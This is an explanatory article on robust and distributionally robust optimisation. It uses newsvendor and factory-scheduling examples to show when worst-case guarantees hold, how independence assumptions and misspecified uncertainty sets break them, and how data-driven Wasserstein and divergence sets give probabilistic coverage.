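# Robust optimisation and training when the model is wrong: when worst-case guarantees hold

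## What do robust methods promise, and how can their model be wrong?

Robust optimisation is a branch of applied mathematics for making good choices when some of the numbers in a problem are uncertain. Optimisation usually treats one forecast as true and picks the option that scores best under it. A planner using a robust method instead specifies a range of possibilities and picks the option whose worst result across that range is least bad. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) lists applications in finance, energy, supply chains, healthcare and engineering, and machine-learning researchers have used the same idea to train classifiers and robot controllers. Robust methods guarantee that performance will not fall below a certain level, but the guarantee depends on a model of the world that may be wrong.

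A decision, $x$, is whatever the planner controls, such as an order size, a portfolio or a robot's policy. A scenario, $z$, specifies everything that affects the outcome but is outside the planner's control. The loss, $\ell(x,z)$, measures how badly decision $x$ turns out in scenario $z$. When the outcome is money, the loss is negative profit. The nominal model is the planner's best guess about the world, which may be one scenario, a probability distribution over scenarios or a simulator.

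### The newsvendor

Operations researchers have a standard toy problem for all this. A newsvendor must decide tonight how many papers to order for tomorrow. Each paper costs 3, sells for 10 and is worthless the day after. If the vendor orders $q$ papers and $v$ customers turn up, the profit is

$$\pi(q,v) = 10\min(q,v) - 3q.$$

A newspaper vendor loses 3 on every unsold copy and misses 7 in profit for every customer who finds the stand empty. The vendor believes that demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 30, but assumes nothing else about its distribution. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) study this form of the problem in *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification*. It goes back to Herbert Scarf, who worked out the order quantity with the best worst-case outcome in 1958.

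### Four objectives

"Choose well under uncertainty" can mean several things. In the notation above, four of them are:

- Nominal: $\min_x \ell(x,\hat z)$, where $\hat z$ is the best guess.
- Scenario average: $\min_x \sum_i p_i\,\ell(x,z_i)$, where $p_i$ is the weight on scenario $z_i$.
- Worst case: $\min_x \max_{z\in\mathcal Z} \ell(x,z)$, where $\mathcal Z$ is the uncertainty set, the collection of scenarios against which the planner wants protection.
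- Minimax regret: $\min_x \max_{z\in\mathcal Z}\,[\,\ell(x,z)-\min_{x'}\ell(x',z)\,]$, where the bracket is the regret, the shortfall against the decision that would have been best had the planner known $z$.

(If the best guess is a whole distribution, the nominal objective is itself an average, taken under that distribution.)

A simplified newsvendor problem is enough to show how all four differ. Suppose demand will be 70, 100 or 130, the best guess is 100, and the scenario average gives each level equal weight. The table shows profits, and higher is better in every column except the last.

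| Order | Demand 70 | Demand 100 | Demand 130 | Average | Worst profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 490 | 490 | 490 | 490 | 490 | 420 |
| 100 | 400 | 700 | 700 | 600 | 400 | 210 |
| 112 | 364 | 664 | 784 | 604 | 364 | 126 |
| 130 | 310 | 610 | 910 | 610 | 310 | 180 |

The best order is 100 under the nominal objective, 130 under the average, 70 under the worst case and 112 under minimax regret. Each would still be best if the vendor could order any number of papers, not just one of these four. The values in the average column are close, though, and the best order there depends on the weights. With half the weight on demand of 100 and a quarter on each of the others, the order of 100 is best instead, with an average of 625 against 610 for the order of 130.

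The statistician Abraham Wald developed the worst-case rule, often called maximin because it maximises the minimum payoff. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Wald was concerned about where a planner's probabilities are supposed to come from. Leonard Savage thought the rule "ultrapessimistic" and, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts, proposed the regret criterion in his 1951 review of Wald's book. Readers sometimes confuse the two rules, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that they agree only in special cases. In the table, low demand is the worst scenario for every order above 70, so maximin guards against it. Maximin ignores the 420 that an order of 70 would forgo on a busy day, which minimax regret counts.

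Planners can also mix averaging with worst cases. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) describes a planner who will commit to upper and lower probabilities but not to exact ones, and who then minimises the largest average loss consistent with them. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) generalises this move. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it as

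$$\min_x \max_{P\in\mathcal P} \mathbb E_P[\ell(x,Z)],$$

where the ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ contains probability distributions instead of single scenarios. All distributions with mean 100 and standard deviation 30 form such a set, and this is exactly what the newsvendor believes. Another common choice is every distribution within some distance, the radius, of the nominal one.

### What the guarantee says

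Call the worst performance over the set the certified value, and write $V$ for it in terms of loss. If $x^*$ is the chosen decision, then $V$ is the largest value of $\ell(x^*,z)$ as $z$ runs over $\mathcal Z$. It follows at once that

$$\text{if } z_{\text{true}}\in\mathcal Z,\ \text{ then }\ \ell(x^*,z_{\text{true}})\le V.$$

The proof follows directly from the definition of a maximum. The same guarantee holds for DRO, with the true distribution in place of the true scenario and expected loss in place of loss. Both guarantees require coverage, meaning that the truth lies in the set.

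In the table, an order of 70 guarantees a profit of 490 for any demand from 70 to 130, but if demand is 40, the profit is only 190. Similarly, an order of 112 limits regret to 126 within that range, but at a demand of 40 the regret is 216.

Specialists in robust optimisation state the condition openly. Gorissen and colleagues repeat a founding assumption of the field, that the decision maker takes responsibility for the consequences "when, and only when" the data fall within the chosen set. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) adds that the constraints may or may not hold outside the set. A robust decision can therefore still do well there, but without a guarantee.

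Methods that average over possible states also depend on the model being right. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) starts from a planner who "believes that the true state of nature lies in a specified state space", and only then introduces averaging, maximin and minimax regret. The average of 610 in the table is correct only if the weights are correct. Sampling methods need a similar assumption. In the scenario approach, which Kuhn and colleagues survey, a planner replaces an infinite list of constraints with a finite number drawn at random from some distribution $\mathbb Q$. If the problem is convex and the sample is large enough, then with confidence $1-\eta$ the resulting decision violates a new constraint drawn from $\mathbb Q$ with probability at most $\delta$. The required sample grows roughly as $(d+\log(1/\eta))/\delta$, where $d$ is the number of decision variables.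 Both probabilities are calculated under $\mathbb Q$, so if real scenarios follow a different distribution, a larger sample doesn't correct the mismatch.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Economists distinguish three levels of uncertainty. Hansen and Marinacci (2017), in *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification*, define risk as uncertainty within a model, where the outcome is unknown but its probabilities are known. Ambiguity is uncertainty across models, where nobody knows how much weight each one deserves. Misspecification is uncertainty about the models themselves, which are approximations with unknown flaws. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describes the last two in terms of sets. Under ambiguity, the planner has a set of candidate distributions and assumes that one of them is right, without knowing which. Under misspecification,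 the true distribution may lie outside the set.

Formenti introduces the subject with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet on red is pure risk, with a known 1/3 chance of winning, while a bet on black is ambiguous, because its chance is anywhere from 0 to 2/3 depending on which of the 61 possible mixtures the urn holds. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability for black can justify both preferences, because the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3. Maximin justifies both, because red guarantees a 1/3 chance and black guarantees none, while "black or yellow" guarantees 2/3 and "red or yellow" only 1/3.

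Now suppose that whoever filled the urn secretly swapped fifteen of the red balls for green ones. The chance of red is then 1/6, so the guarantee of 1/3 is false. The model is misspecified because the urn's true contents are not among the 61 mixtures, and searching those mixtures more carefully would not have exposed the error.

The line between ambiguity and misspecification can look artificial, as *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021) acknowledges, because it depends on the planner's choice of set. If the planner adds the mixtures with green balls to the set, what was misspecification becomes ambiguity, which the worst-case rule can handle. But a very large set can make the guarantee useless, even though it still holds. If the newsvendor's demand could be anything from zero upwards, the worst case for every order is zero demand. An order of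 $q$ papers then loses $3q$, so the best worst-case order is no papers. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, note that a planner who knew exactly how the model was wrong would repair it, while one who allows for too many possible flaws may find little of value left to say.

Formal decision theory has mostly assumed that the correct model is among those the planner has written down. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) traces this assumption to Wald and calls it "often questionable". The paper's own criterion drops the assumption by penalising departures from the planner's set of models instead of forbidding them. The paper also quotes the statistician George Box, who held that all models are wrong and that we should look for the errors that matter, not worry about mice "when there are tigers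 abroad".

### Where the errors come from

The most ordinary error is a wrong parameter. Gorissen and colleagues attribute such errors to measurement, estimation and imperfect implementation, since nobody can carry out a computed solution exactly. Suppose a factory has 100 machine-hours and its nominal model puts each unit at 2 hours. The best plan is to make 50 units, using every hour. If a unit really takes 2.02 hours, one per cent more, the plan needs 101 hours and the factory cannot complete it. *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2021) gives the general warning that a small error can make the best plan impossible. Optimisation adds to the problem because it pushes plans to their limits and tends to favour decisions whose payoff the model overstates. Kuhn and colleagues collect several names for this effect from different fields, including "optimizer's curse". Uncertainty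 sets are best suited to wrong parameters. A factory that plans for anything up to 2.1 hours per unit makes 47 units, and can still finish them if each takes 2.02 hours.

A planner can have the mean and standard deviation of demand right but the form of the distribution wrong. Suppose demand is 10 on one day in ten and 110 on the rest, or is 70 or 130 with equal chance. Both distributions have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, but an order of 100 papers earns 610 on average under the first and 550 under the second. It would earn about 580 if demand followed a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation. If demand actually follows either of the first two distributions, a vendor who assumes the normal curve has a misspecified model. A vendor whose ambiguity set holds every distribution with that mean and standard deviation faces only ambiguity, because the set already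 contains all three. How much the error matters also depends on what the model is used for, and someone who only wanted to know the average number of customers would lose nothing by assuming a normal curve. *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses* (Grünwald, 2016) takes up a similar observation by Watson and Holmes that a wrong model can be adequate in one context and grossly inadequate in another.

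A missing variable or mechanism is harder to put in a set. Suppose that customers who find the stand empty start buying from a rival. Then today's order changes next week's demand, but the newsvendor's model assumes that demand doesn't depend on past orders. A wide enough range of demands would include next week's lower figure, but the model would still leave out the fact that cautious ordering causes it. An order of 70, the safe choice in the table, could drive customers away.

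In distribution shift, the model may fit past data very well, but the distribution then changes. Liu and colleagues show this with a year of daily demand for a brand of drinking water. They compute a 95% confidence interval for the mean from each month's data, then check whether the following month's mean falls inside it. It did so in 2 cases out of 11, and the variance did so in 1 out of 11. If days were independent and the distribution stable, sampling noise in the following month's average would still cause a miss about one time in six. The mean missed nine times in eleven, so a vendor who built an ambiguity set from the previous month's interval would have had the wrong set for most of the year.

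Finally, the objective can be wrong. Suppose the vendor's contract charges 5 for every customer turned away, and the profit formula omits this charge. The certified profit for an order of 70 was 490, but at a demand of 130 the vendor turns away 60 customers and nets 190. High demand, which did not reduce that order's profit under the old formula, is now its worst case. With the charge included, the worst-case rule would choose 100 from the four orders in the table. The certificate failed even though the set included a demand of 130. A larger set would not have helped, because the mistake is in $\ell$ and not in $\mathcal Z$.

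## What is left of a worst-case guarantee when the truth lies outside the set?

When the truth lies outside the uncertainty set, the certified value no longer bounds the loss. The loss may exceed it slightly or greatly, depending on what the set leaves out and how fast the loss grows outside the set.

### Three shapes for a set

Suppose a factory has accepted 100 jobs. Each should take 2 hours of machine time but could take up to 0.2 hours more or less. Reserving 200 hours is enough if every job takes 2 hours, and the planner must decide how large a buffer to add.

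Written generally, the constraint is $\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$, where $x_j\ge 0$ is the amount of activity $j$, $a_j$ is the uncertain quantity of a resource that each unit uses, and $b$ is the quantity available. A robust plan must satisfy this for every $a$ in the uncertainty set $\mathcal U$. That is usually an infinite list of constraints, but a plan that satisfies the worst one satisfies them all:

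$$\max_{a\in\mathcal U}\ \sum_j a_j x_j \le b.$$

Specialists call this the robust counterpart of the original constraint. If $\bar a_j$ is the nominal value of a coefficient and $\hat a_j$ is the largest error the planner expects in it, the left side becomes $\sum_j \bar a_j x_j$ plus a buffer that depends on the shape of the set. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) surveys the three most common shapes.

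| Set | Errors it allows | Buffer | Buffer for the 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Every coefficient at its limit at once | $\sum_j \hat a_j x_j$ | 20 hours |
| Ellipsoid of radius $\Omega$ | Squared errors, as fractions of their limits, adding up to at most $\Omega^2$ | $\Omega\sqrt{\sum_j \hat a_j^2x_j^2}$ | $2\,\Omega$ hours |
| Budgeted set with budget $\Gamma$ | At most $\Gamma$ coefficients away from their nominal values | The $\Gamma$ largest values of $\hat a_j x_j$, added up | $0.2\,\Gamma$ hours |

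With $\Omega=2.5$ and $\Gamma=25$, the ellipsoid and the budgeted set both give a buffer of 5 hours, a quarter of what the box requires. In the ellipsoid's worst case, every job runs 0.05 hours late. In the budgeted set's, 25 jobs run 0.2 hours late and the rest are on time. The reduction depends on having many jobs. With only four, the same ellipsoid gives a buffer of 1 hour, more than the box's 0.8. Box and budgeted sets also keep a linear problem linear, while an ellipsoid turns it into a slightly harder convex problem that standard software can solve.

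### Where independence enters

A 5-hour buffer leaves out most of the ways in which 100 jobs could run late. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, who introduced the budgeted set, justified this with a probability bound. If $n$ coefficients are uncertain, and their errors are independent and symmetric around zero, a plan that satisfies the robust counterpart violates the true constraint with probability at most

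$$e^{-\Gamma^2/2n}.$$

For $\Gamma=25$ and $n=100$, this bound is 4.4%. Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski had earlier found a similar bound for ellipsoids, $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$, which is also 4.4% at $\Omega=2.5$.

The proof is short when all the jobs are alike. Let $\eta_j$ be the error in job $j$ as a fraction of 0.2 hours, so that it lies between $-1$ and 1. The factory runs out of time when $\sum_j\eta_j>\Gamma$. For any $\theta>0$,

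$$\mathbb P\Big(\sum_j\eta_j>\Gamma\Big)\ \le\ e^{-\theta\Gamma}\,\mathbb E\Big[e^{\theta\sum_j\eta_j}\Big]\ =\ e^{-\theta\Gamma}\prod_j\mathbb E\big[e^{\theta\eta_j}\big]\ \le\ e^{-\theta\Gamma}\,e^{n\theta^2/2}.$$

The first inequality is Markov's, which holds for any distribution. The equality then replaces the expectation of a product with a product of expectations, and this is where the proof uses independence. The last inequality uses symmetry. Since $\eta_j$ and $-\eta_j$ are equally likely, $\mathbb E[e^{\theta\eta_j}]$ equals $\mathbb E[\cosh(\theta\eta_j)]$, which is at most $\cosh\theta$ and therefore at most $e^{\theta^2/2}$. Setting $\theta=\Gamma/n$ gives the result. (When jobs differ in size, a violation still requires a weighted sum of the $\eta_j$ to exceed $\Gamma$, with no weight above 1, and the remaining steps are the same.)

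Symmetry matters less than independence here, because Hoeffding's lemma gives the same $e^{\theta^2/2}$ for any error between $-1$ and 1 with mean zero. But the nominal times must be right on average. If jobs actually average 2.06 hours, the expected overrun is 6 hours and the buffer is already too small.

Now suppose all the errors have one cause. The factory cuts a batch of metal that is equally likely to be hard or soft, and every job takes 2.2 hours if the metal is hard and 1.8 if it is soft. Each error, taken alone, is still symmetric and within its limit. But the total is either 220 hours or 180, so a plan that allows 205 hours fails half the time. The proof replaced a single expectation with a product of 100 expectations, which was at most $e^{3.125}$, or about 23. With a common cause, that single expectation is $\cosh(25)$, or about 36 billion.

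The plan fails almost as often when the common cause is much weaker. If the metal contributes 0.06 hours to every job's error, all up or all down, and an independent coin flip for each job contributes the other 0.14, the correlation between any two jobs is only about 0.16, yet the plan fails about 38% of the time. With fully independent errors of 0.2 hours up or down, it would fail about 0.6% of the time. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) makes the same point about medical decision models. It argues that independence is a substantive assumption and should not be a convenient default, because two treatment effects that rise and fall together are more likely to both turn out badly than if they were independent.

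A planner who knows the covariances doesn't have to assume that the jobs are independent. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis bound the probability of an overrun by $1/(1+\Delta^2)$ for a buffer of $\Delta$ standard deviations of the total. Limiting that probability to 5% requires $\Delta=\sqrt{19}$, or about 4.4. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025) uses the same factor to size a set that models dependence between parameters directly. Without the independence assumption, the buffer has to be larger: 8.7 hours for the independent jobs and 27 for the weakly correlated ones. The box needs only 20 hours and never fails while the individual limits hold, so the planner may as well use it in the correlated case. The covariances can also be wrong, and then this bound fails too.

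### A bound for truths outside the set

In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the certified value $V$ is the largest expected loss over the set $\mathcal P$, so the true expected loss cannot exceed it when the true distribution $P^*$ is in $\mathcal P$. If $P^*$ is outside, something can still be said when the loss changes gradually. Suppose that moving the scenario by one unit never changes the loss by more than $L$. Mathematicians then call the loss $L$-Lipschitz. The other ingredient is a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1(P,Q)$ is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn $P$ into $Q$. The distance from $P^*$ to the set is its distance to the nearest member. Then

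$$\mathbb E_{P^*}[\ell(x^*,Z)]\ \le\ V+L\cdot W_1(P^*,\mathcal P).$$

For any $P$ in the set and any plan for moving probability from $P$ to $P^*$, the expected loss under $P$ is at most $V$, and the move raises it by at most $L$ times the average distance moved. Choosing the $P$ nearest to $P^*$ and the plan with the smallest average distance gives the bound.

So a small misspecification does limited harm, provided $L$ is not too large. The planner rarely knows the distance to the truth, but can use the bound to calculate how large that distance can be while the decision is still guaranteed to remain acceptable. If a vendor has a certified profit of 560, needs at least 400 and loses at most 10 for each missing customer, profit will be at least 400 as long as the truth is within 16 customers of the set.

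The bound gives no guarantee when the loss jumps. Suppose the factory must pay a fine of 1,000 if it runs over by any amount. If its plan uses exactly the 205 hours available in the worst case, it pays nothing for any job times in the set. But if 100 jobs each take 0.0001 hours longer than in that worst case, it pays the full fine. No finite $L$ can bound this jump. Hard constraints have the same problem, because the probability of breaking one is the expectation of a loss that jumps from 0 to 1. The Lipschitz bound therefore cannot restore the 4.4% guarantee if the errors turn out to be dependent.

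It can limit the size of a violation, however. If the factory can work overtime, its loss is the number of hours over 205, which rises by one for each extra hour of work. When hard metal makes every job take 2.2 hours, the factory works 15 hours of overtime, whereas a factory without overtime would break its promise.

### Scarf's newsvendor with the wrong mean

The newsvendor's loss is gradual, so the bound applies. Papers cost 3 and sell for 10, and the vendor believes that demand has mean $\mu=100$ and standard deviation $\sigma=30$. Scarf's solution starts from the identity $\min(q,v)=\tfrac12(q+v-|q-v|)$. The average of $|q-v|$ cannot exceed the square root of the average of $(q-v)^2$, which is $(q-\mu)^2+\sigma^2$. Expected profit is therefore at least

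$$5\Big(q+\mu-\sqrt{(q-\mu)^2+\sigma^2}\Big)-3q.$$

For orders near the ones considered here, some distribution with the right mean and deviation attains this value, so it is the exact worst case. Maximising it over $q$ gives

$$q^*=\mu+\sigma\,\frac{0.4}{2\sqrt{0.3\times0.7}}\approx 113.1,\qquad \text{certified profit}=7\mu-\sigma\sqrt{21}\approx 562.5.$$

In the worst case, demand is about 80 on 70% of days and 146 on the rest. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) explains that Scarf's rule orders more than mean demand whenever a missed sale costs more than an unsold copy. Here a missed sale costs 7 and an unsold copy costs 3, so the order exceeds the mean.

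The certificate still holds if only the shape of the distribution is wrong. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, the order earns about 595 when demand is normal, within 0.5 of what the best possible order would earn. It earns 576 if demand is 70 or 130 with equal chance, and 661 if demand is 10 on one day in ten and 110 on the rest. All three figures exceed the certified 562.5 because the certificate covers every demand distribution with this mean and standard deviation.

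If demand is instead normal with mean 80 and standard deviation 30, the order of 113.1 earns about 440, which is 122 below the certificate. Profit falls by at most 10 for each missing customer, and the truth is 20 customers away from the set, since shifting this distribution up by 20 would put it inside. The fallback bound is therefore $562.5-10\times20=362.5$. The exact worst case for this order, over all distributions with mean 80 and standard deviation 30, is about 403. The bound is lower because it subtracts 10 for every missing customer, including those the vendor would have turned away anyway.

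The order itself was fairly good. A vendor who knew the true distribution would order about 96 papers and earn 456, only about 15 more. Most of the damage comes from relying on the guaranteed profit figure. If the vendor had agreed to pay 500 a day for the stand because profit was "guaranteed" to be above 560, the business would lose about 60 a day.

### Enlarging the set in the right direction

The obvious remedy is to enlarge the set, which the newsvendor can do in at least two ways. The vendor can keep the mean at 100 and allow any standard deviation up to 60, or keep the standard deviation at 30 or less and allow any mean from 80 to 100. Liu and colleagues note that when the mean and variance each lie in an interval, the worst case always combines the lowest mean with the highest variance. Scarf's formula therefore solves both versions.

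| Set | Order | Certified profit | Profit if demand is normal, mean 80, deviation 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 100, deviation 30 | 113.1 | 562.5 | 440 |
| Mean 100, deviation up to 60 | 126.2 | 425 | 413 |
| Mean 80 to 100, deviation up to 30 | 93.1 | 422.5 | 455 |

Both larger sets lower the certificate by about 140, but the certificate is true only for the set that includes lower means. With a wider range of deviations, the vendor orders more papers, because a high-margin seller wants stock for the busy days that a large variance brings. That is the wrong response if the mean is lower. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) warn in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a robust decision can be more fragile than the nominal one. That happens here, since a vendor who assumed normal demand with mean 100 would order 116 papers and earn 436, more than the 413 from the robust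 order of 126.

The factory has the same difficulty. Doubling $\Gamma$ from 25 to 50 doubles the buffer to 10 hours and reduces the Bertsimas–Sim bound from 4.4% to about four in a million. But if hard metal delays every job by 0.2 hours, the true chance of failure is still one half. Raising $\Gamma$ lets more jobs run late, but the budgeted set doesn't include the case in which they all do until $\Gamma$ reaches 100.

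A larger set can therefore raise the reported level of protection without protecting against the error that occurs. A planner has to ask which errors are plausible and whether the set contains them before asking how big the set should be.

### Are worst-case decisions too conservative?

Critics usually complain that robust methods give up too much performance in ordinary conditions. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) describes this conservatism as a hurdle to adoption where extreme caution is not warranted.

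The newsvendor example partly supports the complaint. Allowing for a mean of 80 reduces the order from 113 to 93, which gains 15 a day if the mean is 80 and costs 32 a day if demand is normal with mean 100. If those are the only two possibilities, the smaller order is better on average only if the vendor thinks the low mean is at least twice as likely as the high one. The smaller order may still suit a vendor who needs a reliable minimum profit, but probably not one who wants the highest average profit.

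Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in supermarket data. For one brand of drinking water, they set orders from one month's demand and measured profit in the next. When demand was stable, Scarf's rule earned less than the nominal order, which treats the first month's data as the true distribution. Scarf's rule earned 8% more after a moderate change in demand and 36% more after a large one. But they picked those three pairs of months to show different amounts of change. They also tested 100 products using randomly chosen months, and their reported averages imply that the nominal order earned about 4 to 5% more than Scarf's.

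Defenders reply that much of the excess caution comes from badly designed sets. Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Weighted Limit Theorems*, compare two ways of using the central limit theorem, the result that the sum of many independent errors is roughly normal. An older method applies it to the plain sum of the coefficients, ignoring how much of each the plan uses. Their method applies it to the weighted sum in the constraint. In 16,000 knapsack problems, where the task is to pack the most valuable items into a limited capacity, they allowed a 5% chance of exceeding the capacity. Plans from the older sets almost never exceeded it. The new plans exceeded it between 3.45% and 4.95% of the time on average, and were worth 20.9% more.

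That is a substantial gain, but it still depends on the errors being independent. For the 100 jobs, if every error is 0.2 hours up or down, the new method reduces the buffer to about 3.3 hours. The batch of hard metal would still exceed that buffer half the time. Some of the apparently wasted buffer under the older sets may have been protecting planners against dependence they had not modelled.

Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis offer a different defence, based on 300 months of returns for ten assets. They compared robust portfolios with ones that minimised the exact probability of a loss under the historical distribution. On the original data, the exact method reduced that probability by at most 2 to 3% relative to the better robust methods. They then multiplied each past return by a random factor within 2% of one, and at every return level at least one robust portfolio did better than the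 exact one. Portfolios from the budgeted set had looked overcautious on the original data, but they hardly changed even with 5% errors. They reported only one random trial, which they describe as typical, and the errors were small and independent, the kind these sets handle best.

A worst-case decision may also be sensible outside the set, for a reason unrelated to the worst case. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) shows that Scarf's order is exactly optimal for a version of Student's $t$ distribution, in which extreme demand is far more common than under a normal curve. That distribution has infinite variance, so it lies outside Scarf's set and the worst-case guarantee does not cover it. In the paper's experiments, which concern sellers who need to avoid running out, robust orders beat orders computed from an exponential or lognormal model when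 the true demand included even a small share of heavy-tailed demand.

Gotoh and colleagues think the argument about conservatism is hard to settle because planners usually measure how much robustness worsens average performance, but not how much it reduces sensitivity to model error. For small sets, they show that the worst-case expected loss is roughly the nominal expected loss plus a multiple of this sensitivity, which is how fast the loss rises as the model becomes slightly wrong. If the set contains every modest reweighting of the nominal scenarios, as measured by a common family of distances, the sensitivity is the standard deviation of the loss. A planner can then plot average performance against sensitivity and see where extra protection starts to require a large sacrifice in average performance.

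In the simplified newsvendor problem, demand is equally likely to be 70, 100 or 130 papers. Ordering 130 earns 610 on average with a standard deviation of 245, while ordering 100 earns 600 with a standard deviation of 141. Giving up 10 of average profit for that much less sensitivity looks like a good trade. Ordering 70 reduces the sensitivity to zero, because it earns 490 every time, but it lowers average profit by another 110. That zero sensitivity applies only to changes in the probabilities of those three demands. Reweighting them can't introduce a demand of 40, which would leave 30 of the 70 papers unsold.

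## When do guarantees built from data hold?

A planner who builds an ambiguity set from data has to choose its type as well as its radius. Some types only reweight the recorded demands, while others also allow for demands that nobody has recorded. For some types, statisticians can prove that the set probably contains the true distribution, but only if the data come from the distribution that will apply when the decision takes effect.

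### What each type of set leaves out

Suppose the newsvendor's records contain demands of 70, 100 and 130 equally often. The usual nominal model is the empirical distribution, which gives every recorded day the same weight. Here it has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 24.5.

A moment set, like Scarf's, contains every distribution with certain moments, such as a given mean and standard deviation. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set always includes some that a planner with plenty of data could rule out. The set also doesn't shrink to a single distribution as data accumulate. Scarf's vendor would still get a certificate of 562.5 even if years of records showed that demand was normally distributed and the order earned 595.

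The other two types contain every distribution within some radius of the nominal one, and differ in how they measure distance. A $\phi$-divergence compares probabilities outcome by outcome. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ under the nominal distribution $P$ and $q_i$ under an alternative $Q$, the divergence is

$$D_\phi(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i p_i\,\phi\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. Choosing $\phi(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i q_i\log(q_i/p_i)$.

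If an outcome does not appear in the data, $p_i$ is zero, and the standard convention replaces that term of the formula with $q_i$ times the limit of $\phi(t)/t$ as $t$ grows. For the KL divergence this limit is infinite, so no finite radius is large enough to include a distribution that gives any probability to a demand of 40, which is absent from the vendor's records. For some other divergences the limit is finite. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Multimodal Decision-Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (Yu and Basciftci, 2024) uses the variation distance, with $\phi(t)=|t-1|$, and a version of the $\chi^2$-distance, with $\phi(t)=(t-1)^2/t$. The limit is 1 for both, so a large enough set can include distributions that give probability to outcomes the nominal model rules out.

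The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so a demand of 69 papers counts as close to a recorded demand of 70, even if 69 itself was never recorded. The table compares four ways in which true demand could differ from the records.

| True demand | In the moment set? | KL divergence from the records | Wasserstein distance from the records |
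|---|---|---|---|
| 70 on half of days, 100 and 130 on a quarter each | No, the mean is 92.5 | 0.059 | 7.5 |
| Every demand is 2 lower | No, the mean is 98 | Infinite | 2 |
| 40 instead of 70 on 5% of all days | No, the mean is 98.5 | Infinite | 1.5 |
| About 75.5 or 124.5, with equal chance | Yes | Infinite | 11.8 |

A KL set of radius 0.06 protects the vendor against only the first error, and a Wasserstein set of radius 2 protects against the second and third. The moment set contains the fourth error, which is the furthest from the records in Wasserstein distance, but it excludes a uniform fall of two customers. A planner who expects quiet days to become more common should probably use a divergence, while one who doubts the recorded numbers should use the Wasserstein distance.

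The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. With the data distribution $p$ first, as in $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, it allows $q$ to give probability to unrecorded outcomes. For example, moving 5% of the probability to an unrecorded demand of 40, by scaling all the recorded probabilities down equally, gives a divergence of only $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.051.

Neither direction works if the uncertain quantity is continuous, like a temperature or an asset return. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, explain that a distribution with a density gives zero probability to each exact value in the data, so it lies outside every KL set centred on the empirical distribution, however many samples the planner collects. A Wasserstein set can contain both continuous and discrete distributions.

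### From samples to a guarantee

*From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) shows why the sample average gives no reliable upper bound on expected cost, even with a lot of data. By the central limit theorem, the true expected cost of a fixed decision exceeds its sample average about half the time in large samples. Collecting more data makes the excess smaller but no less likely. Choosing the decision with the lowest sample average makes an underestimate even more likely.

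Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn put a Wasserstein set around the data to obtain a bound that holds with high probability. Let $P^*$ be the true distribution, $\hat P_N$ the empirical distribution of $N$ samples, and $m$ the number of uncertain quantities in each sample. The argument has four steps.

1. The planner draws the $N$ samples independently from $P^*$.
2. A concentration bound limits the chance that the samples give a misleading picture. For any distance $\varepsilon\le 1$, and any $m$ other than 2, where the formula is slightly more complicated,
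$$\mathbb P\big[W_1(P^*,\hat P_N)\ge\varepsilon\big]\ \le\ c_1\,e^{-c_2N\varepsilon^{\max(m,2)}}.$$
The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $m$ and on how quickly the tails of $P^*$ fall away.
3. The planner picks an acceptable failure probability $\beta$, such as 5%, sets the right side equal to it and solves for the radius:
$$\varepsilon_N=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)}.$$
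4. The set of all distributions within $\varepsilon_N$ of the data now contains $P^*$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. Whenever it does, the true expected loss of the robust decision is at most the certified value.

The last step is the same one-line argument as for any worst-case guarantee, and the coverage it needs comes from statistics. The probability $1-\beta$ describes repeated data collection, so if many vendors each drew their own samples and followed this recipe, at least 95% of them would get a true certificate. The certificate bounds only average profit, so a given vendor's profit may fall below the certified value on more than 5% of days.

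The bound in step 2 also requires light tails, meaning that $\mathbb E[\exp(\|Z\|^a)]$ is finite for some $a>1$. Bounded and normal quantities meet this condition, but exponential and lognormal ones do not. Bayesian ambiguity sets use a posterior distribution instead of a concentration bound, but they require the true model to have positive prior weight.

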